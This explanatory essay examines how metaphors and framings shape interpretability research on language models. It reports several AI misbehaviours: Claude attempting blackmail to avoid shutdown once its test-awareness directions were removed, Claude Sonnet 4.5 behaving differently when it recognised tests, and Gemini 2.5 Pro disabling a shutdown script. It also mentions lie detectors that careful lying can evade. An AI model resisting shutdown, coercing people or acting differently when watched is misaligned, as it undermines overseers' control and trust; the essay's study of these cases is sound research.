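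Neel Nanda offered an explanation that doesn't need neuroscience in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses Anthropic invited. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to store the 7 somewhere. Many parts of the network may need such intermediate results, so storing them in a consistent format is efficient, just as programmers agree on how the parts of a program exchange data. Nanda and two junior researchers replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and he found the evidence for such a shared store overwhelming. He thought the workspace hypothesis had made useful predictions, but warned that results are easy to overinterpret after the fact.

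### Whether it is a workspace, and whether that means consciousness

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a model can report and reason with some of its representations but not the rest. A stronger claim is that these reportable representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure global workspace theory describes, including separate specialised processors that all receive its contents.

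Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim and suggestive for a unified stream. The paper does not show the separate processors. They also see a problem with the argument that the J-space works like a broadcast because its directions affect so much of the network. The lens selects directions by their influence on the model's output, so their unusually wide influence may partly result from how they were selected. This objection doesn't apply to the Spanish experiment, where the same direction mattered in some tasks and not in others.

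Dehaene and Naccache were more enthusiastic and called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They were impressed that the division had emerged in training without anyone designing it. They also listed large differences from the human brain: the J-space isn't a dedicated population of cells, and Claude has no activity of its own between inputs, no body that can feel pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of past conversations. They think consciousness consists of information entering a workspace, and they expect that the further question of what it feels like will dissolve as researchers understand the processing better. Readers who don't share that view can accept every experimental result in the paper and still doubt that Claude has experiences.

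Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. They say that a language model reproduces only some of the theory's architecture, since it has no clearly separate processors and no loops that feed information back within a single pass. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss plans that don't. They also say that their results are irrelevant to theories that tie consciousness to a biological substrate. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about experience in language models, though they think the paper should make people consider it modestly more likely.

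### From results to headlines

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe part of a program as doing something the researcher hasn't yet shown it does. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he imagined a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 performs some part of understanding. One of his real examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

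"J-space" is close to what McDermott recommended, because the name comes from the mathematics. The Spanish experiment is just as strong under that name, since it showed that changing certain directions altered some answers and left others alone. "Global workspace" adds a comparison with conscious access, and readers can judge separately how well the evidence supports it. The team also had more justification for using that name than McDermott's programmer had for his, since several of its tests could have failed.

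Statements about what a model notices are harder to support. In one experiment, the team told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readout, and the word "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, says that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". The paper calls this interpretation speculative, because "damn" may be a response to the instruction itself. There were also few trials in which Claude suppressed the concept to compare with the failures.

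"Awareness" raises a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. According to the summary, Claude "has privately noticed that the scenario is staged". When the team removed the directions for such words, Claude stated that it was in a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, compared with none before.

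Nanda pointed out that the intervention may change behaviour only by stopping the model from writing words like "test", since what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected some real effect, because Claude had not attempted blackmail even in the original trials where it never mentioned a test. The experiment is better evidence that these directions influence behaviour than that Claude had privately noticed it was being tested.

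The press kept some of the caveats. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* said that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. But it also described the J-space as a separate area, although it consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else. An online explainer, *J-Space* (2026), objected to headlines announcing that Anthropic had found consciousness. It said that the J-space is not a hidden room in the network, and it gave the success rate in the tests of flexible use, 76 out of 192. The emphasis on consciousness came partly from the paper itself, in which Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious".

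Coverage of the rhyming poem had changed in a similar way the year before. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* put "thinking" in quotation marks but used none when it reported that the scientists had observed Claude planning ahead. VentureBeat's headline said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". Someone who reads only a network's output can't see any of its intermediate results, but "secretly" suggests that the model was hiding its rhyme. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that such planning was "probably happening all over the place". In Ma and Rui's later tests, only one of the models used the information about the rhyme at the line break.

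## Rival framings, and the evidence that a framing changes research

The words researchers use among themselves might influence their research, unlike a headline, which is written after the research is over. If they do, researchers who use a different framing should end up measuring different things.

Suppose somebody asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Researchers could study this mistake in at least four ways.

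| Framing | What researchers would measure | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Which features are active before "Sydney", and what the model says when somebody suppresses or replaces them | The part responsible for the mistake |
| Program | What each internal value stands for, and how the weights use it | A rule that also predicts the model's other mistakes |
| Physics | How the rate of false answers varies with the size of the model or the amount of training data | A formula with a few variables that fits many models |
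| Engineering | How many false answers remain after each possible remedy | A remedy that works better than the cheaper ones |

All four answers could be true at once. The model might follow a rule of naming the best-known city, and particular features might implement that rule. Such mistakes might be most common for countries that the training data rarely mentions, and access to an encyclopedia might correct them. The framings differ in which of these facts a researcher would look for first.

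### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and give names to the quantities in it. A compiler turns this code into a binary, a long list of machine instructions without the names. Anyone who has only the binary must reverse engineer it to work out what it does.

Chris Olah, whose group had compared features to cells in 2020, developed a comparison between neural networks and compiled computer programs in a June 2022 informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's weights correspond to the program's binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory. A neuron or feature corresponds to a variable, a piece of memory that holds one meaningful quantity.

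Olah used the comparison to explain how understanding a model is possible at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can learn what a model does by trying them all. Programs also accept an enormous number of inputs, but programmers can understand a program because its code is a finite description of what happens to every input. But a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for. He concluded that finding understandable neurons or features is arguably the central task of the field.

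In the Australian case, a researcher would look for variables such as "country" and "best-known city" and for the weights that connect them. If the model follows the proposed rule of naming the best-known city, it should also output "Toronto" for Canada and "Istanbul" for Turkey. If it outputs "Ottawa" and "Ankara", the rule is wrong.

Neural networks differ greatly from ordinary programs. Somebody designed a program's variables, and a reverse engineer tries to recover that design. Gradient descent doesn't compile a network from source code, so the network's activations might not divide into variables at all. Olah accepted that polysemantic neurons made the problem much harder, and he treated the division into separate parts as something mechanistic interpretability needs, not something already shown to exist.

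Chris Olah compared features to cells in 2020 and to variables in 2022, and both times the task was to find them and trace their connections. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he made both kinds of comparison in quick succession. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these models do, biologists would fight for the right to study it, and that if somebody found a binary on the internet with the same abilities, everyone would rush to reverse engineer it. This counts against the idea that biological language made researchers look for features, since the comparison with software gave them an equally good reason to.

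### A few variables for the whole

A physicist can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Some researchers hope to find similar summaries of neural networks. They point to evidence that many different networks follow similar paths during training, and that a simple transformation can often convert one network's representations into another's. They also complain that the search for features adds complexity, because it takes a second network to find millions of features, which somebody then has to interpret.

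A physicist might ignore Australia and ask how often the model is wrong about facts in general. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it answers 40% of questions wrongly when the fact appeared 10 times in its training data, 20% when it appeared 100 times, and 10% when it appeared 1,000 times. The error rate halves with every tenfold increase in the number of appearances *n*, which gives

error rate = 0.8 × *n*^(−0.3)

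The formula predicts an error rate of about 5% for facts that appear 10,000 times, and researchers could test this without examining the network's internals. If the same exponent appeared in many models, that pattern would need an explanation, which a list of one model's features couldn't provide. But the formula can't predict whether the model will get a particular fact right, such as the one about Australia.

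Critics of the physics framing consider this a serious weakness for AI safety. People can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with a single rhyming sentence, and a quantity averaged over millions of weights won't reveal which sentence. One critic proposed that a summary variable is useful only if researchers can use it to steer the model easily and predictably. Temperature meets this standard because a gas is easy to heat.

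Another objection is that the contrast between the two sciences is too neat. Physicists study abrupt changes, such as water freezing, as well as smooth regularities, and some neuroscientists describe the brain with the mathematics of statistical physics. A paper's framing is also an unreliable guide to its methods. Wang and Baker's study of a language model's "embryology", for example, used a measurement from physics and a map from biology in the same experiment.

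### Whatever works

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is the clearest case of a group that changed its framing. At the end of 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and use whichever method solved them, starting with the simplest. In a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the change as a way to ground the research in tasks researchers can test on today's models.

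The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but it didn't know how much accuracy was enough or what an improvement was good for. It learned more from proxy tasks, its term for measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team then reduced its work on autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. One such discovery, which bears directly on false answers, was that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

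Its main example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from autoencoders worked no better than this simple method, despite the effort the field had put into them.

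In another case, the DeepMind team hardly needed interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems under a warning that it would soon shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

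A strict engineer would treat the mistake about Australia the same way, trying a better prompt or a search tool before examining the network's internals. The risk is choosing a poor proxy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but fail on a model that lies more carefully.

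One reader objected in the comments that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that requiring research to have a foreseeable benefit steers people away from such discoveries. The team replied to a similar objection that the objection might be right, and that team members disagreed about how much undirected research to do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability researchers do extra analysis and then compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever beat those methods, whether or not anyone understood the model better. For example, a search tool might correct "Sydney" without explaining what caused it.

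Both objections assume that the engineering framing will change what people do, and it probably will, because it comes with rules. For example, the team advises researchers to check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. But the team decided to change direction before it adopted the new framing, so the framing didn't cause it. The team attributes the change to rapid progress in AI and to disappointing results, and says it doesn't much care whether anyone calls the new work mechanistic interpretability.

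### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists can test a metaphor's influence directly by randomly assigning people different metaphors. In the best-known experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had people read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The paragraph described crime as a beast for half the readers and as a virus for the other half. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

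| Task | Metaphor | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | Favoured enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a solution | Several phrases throughout | 74% | 56% |
| Suggest a solution | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Suggest a solution | None, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| Choose what to investigate | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
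| Choose what to investigate | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Enforcement meant police and prisons, and the alternative was social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. The metaphorical word had no detectable effect when people read it outside the story or at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret the information that follows it. Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 15 of 485 cited it, and most of the rest cited the statistics. Their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

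The task of choosing what to investigate is the closest to research, because a metaphor that affects which evidence people collect could be reinforced by that evidence. In the two experiments where the metaphor was a single word in the first sentence, 63% of Democrats and independents gave answers that fitted the metaphor they had read, but only 49% of Republicans did, about the rate expected by chance.

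In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the experiment four times, adding a control that the original lacked, a version that simply called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's opinions beforehand, and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw.

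Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer had changed. Both they and Steen and colleagues had counted neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated such schemes 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the schemes as reform, they found a difference of about five percentage points in Steen and colleagues' data. Under the old coding, Steen and colleagues' combined data had shown an effect in the wrong direction.

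A result that depends on recoding one answer is not very convincing, even when there is a good reason to recode it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that left the schemes out and offered only police patrols or better education. Among those who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. This is better evidence, but the difference is less than half the one they first reported and only just statistically significant. Reviews that combine many experiments also find that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording on average, with large differences between studies. These findings are consistent with a small effect that appears under some conditions.

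The participants were students and online workers who spent a few minutes considering Addison, a fictional city. They had little other information, and their mistakes had no consequences. An interpretability researcher has years of experience, colleagues who use other metaphors, and new data whenever an experiment fails. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* offers a hint that experience matters. Its first experiment found no overall effect of describing loan fraud as an enemy or a virus. In the second, war language made fraud seem more severe than neutral wording did, but only to people who had never encountered such fraud. The study examined several outcomes and subgroups, so this one result could easily be due to chance.

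Specialists could also be more vulnerable than lay readers in one way, because they hear the same metaphor for years and may never hear another. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite a case described by Kelling, a criminal justice scholar, in which police officers hunting a serial rapist kept information secret to trap him. He attacked 11 girls in 15 months, and Kelling called them victims of a metaphor as well as of a rapist. But detectives also keep information from suspects for practical reasons, so the case doesn't show that the hunting metaphor was to blame.

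### Counting human words in AI papers

Another approach is to look at how researchers actually write. Myra Cheng and colleagues developed AnthroScore, a measure of how far a sentence treats a piece of technology as a person. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which applies it to public discussion of language models, explains the calculation. A program hides the name of the technology and asks a language model how likely various pronouns are to fill the gap:

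score = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

Take the sentence "The model thinks that the capital is Sydney", with "The model" hidden. If the probability is 0.6 for pronouns like "she" and 0.1 for "it", the score is log 6, or about 1.8. For "The model has 70 billion parameters", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.5, for a score of about −3.2. (Both pairs of probabilities are invented.)

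Lujain Ibrahim and Cheng used the measure in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025). The proportion of abstracts with human-like descriptions rose steadily in computational linguistics papers from 2007 to 2022 and in computer science preprints from January 2023 to October 2024. The proportion was higher in papers about language models, and interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were among the topics with the highest rates. Ibrahim and Cheng worry that such language limits which approaches researchers consider.

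The figures show that the language has spread, but not that it changed anyone's research. Language models also became much better at conversation in those years, so researchers more often had reason to write that a model "answers" or "refuses". Interpretability researchers may score highly because they ask what a model knows or represents, and there are few neutral verbs for this. To link the language to changes in research, someone would have to follow the same researchers over time and check whether their experiments changed after their vocabulary did.

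The score is also a poor measure of the organism framing. People refer to a cell, a tomato plant or an ecosystem as "it", so a sentence that describes a network as a growing organism could score as low as one that describes it as a machine.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Kambhampati and colleagues, that phrases such as "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable research. But there is another possible explanation for the research. Models often give better answers when they write out intermediate steps, so researchers would have had a reason to study those steps whatever they were called.

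### Other reasons for the same choices

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a history that resembles a natural experiment. From about 2016, researchers in computational linguistics used linguistics to guide their study of the insides of language models. Around 2021, another group moved from image networks to language models. Many of its members came from outside the field, drawn by worries about the dangers of AI, and they wrote about circuits and reverse engineering. The two groups published in different places and often didn't read each other's work.

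They nevertheless arrived at much the same methods. Both examined single neurons, trained probes, studied attention and tested their explanations by intervening. The newcomers' critics objected more to new names for familiar methods than to unfamiliar methods. Still, the linguists made more use of grammar and the theory of formal languages, and the newcomers put more emphasis on circuits. But the groups also differed in their training, funding and reasons for doing the work, so even these differences can't be attributed to vocabulary alone.

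The label "mechanistic interpretability" may have had more influence on what people read. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the linguists had already learned that probes without proper controls could seem to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers who thought of mechanistic interpretability as a new field had less reason to look for such warnings. Olah coined the name for research that already existed, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Some linguists later adopted it to signal that they were part of the same discussion.

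Saphra and Wiegreffe also document more ordinary reasons for working on a topic. Charities connected with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme brought in people from outside machine learning, and student societies discussed the subject over free meals. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many similar studies followed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven from 2024 alone. The comparison of features with cells had been available since 2020, but the rush began when a tool seemed to work, so the tool explains it better than the comparison does.

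Computing power also limits the choice. The DeepMind researchers began their shutdown investigation by reading the model's written reasoning, partly because examining the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of computing power.

A researcher's training is the hardest cause to separate from a metaphor, because it can supply both the words and the methods. A neuroscientist who starts to study neural networks may talk about lesions and also switch off parts of a network, having learned to do both in the same laboratory. The word and the experiment would then occur together only because they share a cause, and teaching an engineer to say "lesion" might not lead to any new experiments.

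### What would count as steering

A metaphor is a plausible cause of a research choice when it explains the choice and the available tools, funding and evidence do not. One sign would be that researchers kept pursuing a question after the results turned poor, even though they had alternatives that needed fewer resources and their funding did not depend on that question. DeepMind's work on autoencoders fits this pattern only in part. The team admits that it continued for months without learning much, but it attributes this to a convenient measure of progress and a general taste for sophisticated techniques. It also cut back the work after poor results on proxy tasks.

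Another sign that a framing changes research would be a question that researchers could already have answered but ignored until somebody changed the wording. A possible example is the splitting of features in larger autoencoders. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote of carving networks "at their joints" in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and Williams and colleagues argue that splitting looks like a failure only to somebody who expects such joints. Somebody who thought of the features as a map would see a change of scale, and would naturally ask which scale suits which purpose.

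This is a good candidate, but the expectation had another source. In his 2022 note, Olah suggested defining features as the things a network would ideally devote a neuron to if it had enough neurons. That definition implies a fixed list, and it comes from thinking about superposition, with no mention of joints or cells. The case for the map metaphor would be stronger if researchers who adopted it began making comparisons across scales that others with the same autoencoders had neglected. Dated notes and drafts could help show whether the metaphor or the research came first, as Monod's unpublished book did for the "genetic program".

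The most direct test would adapt the Addison experiment. Interpretability researchers would read the same puzzling result with the network described at random as an organism, a program or simply a network, and then choose which of several experiments to run next. The difficulty is finding enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, in which proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ make a certain choice, each group needs about

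*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, by the usual statistical standard. For the 40% and 22% of the 2011 experiment, this comes to about 100 in each group. For the 61.0% and 53.4% of 2015, it comes to about 660. A study of 200 specialists could therefore detect an influence as large as the one first reported, but it would probably miss one of the size found later.
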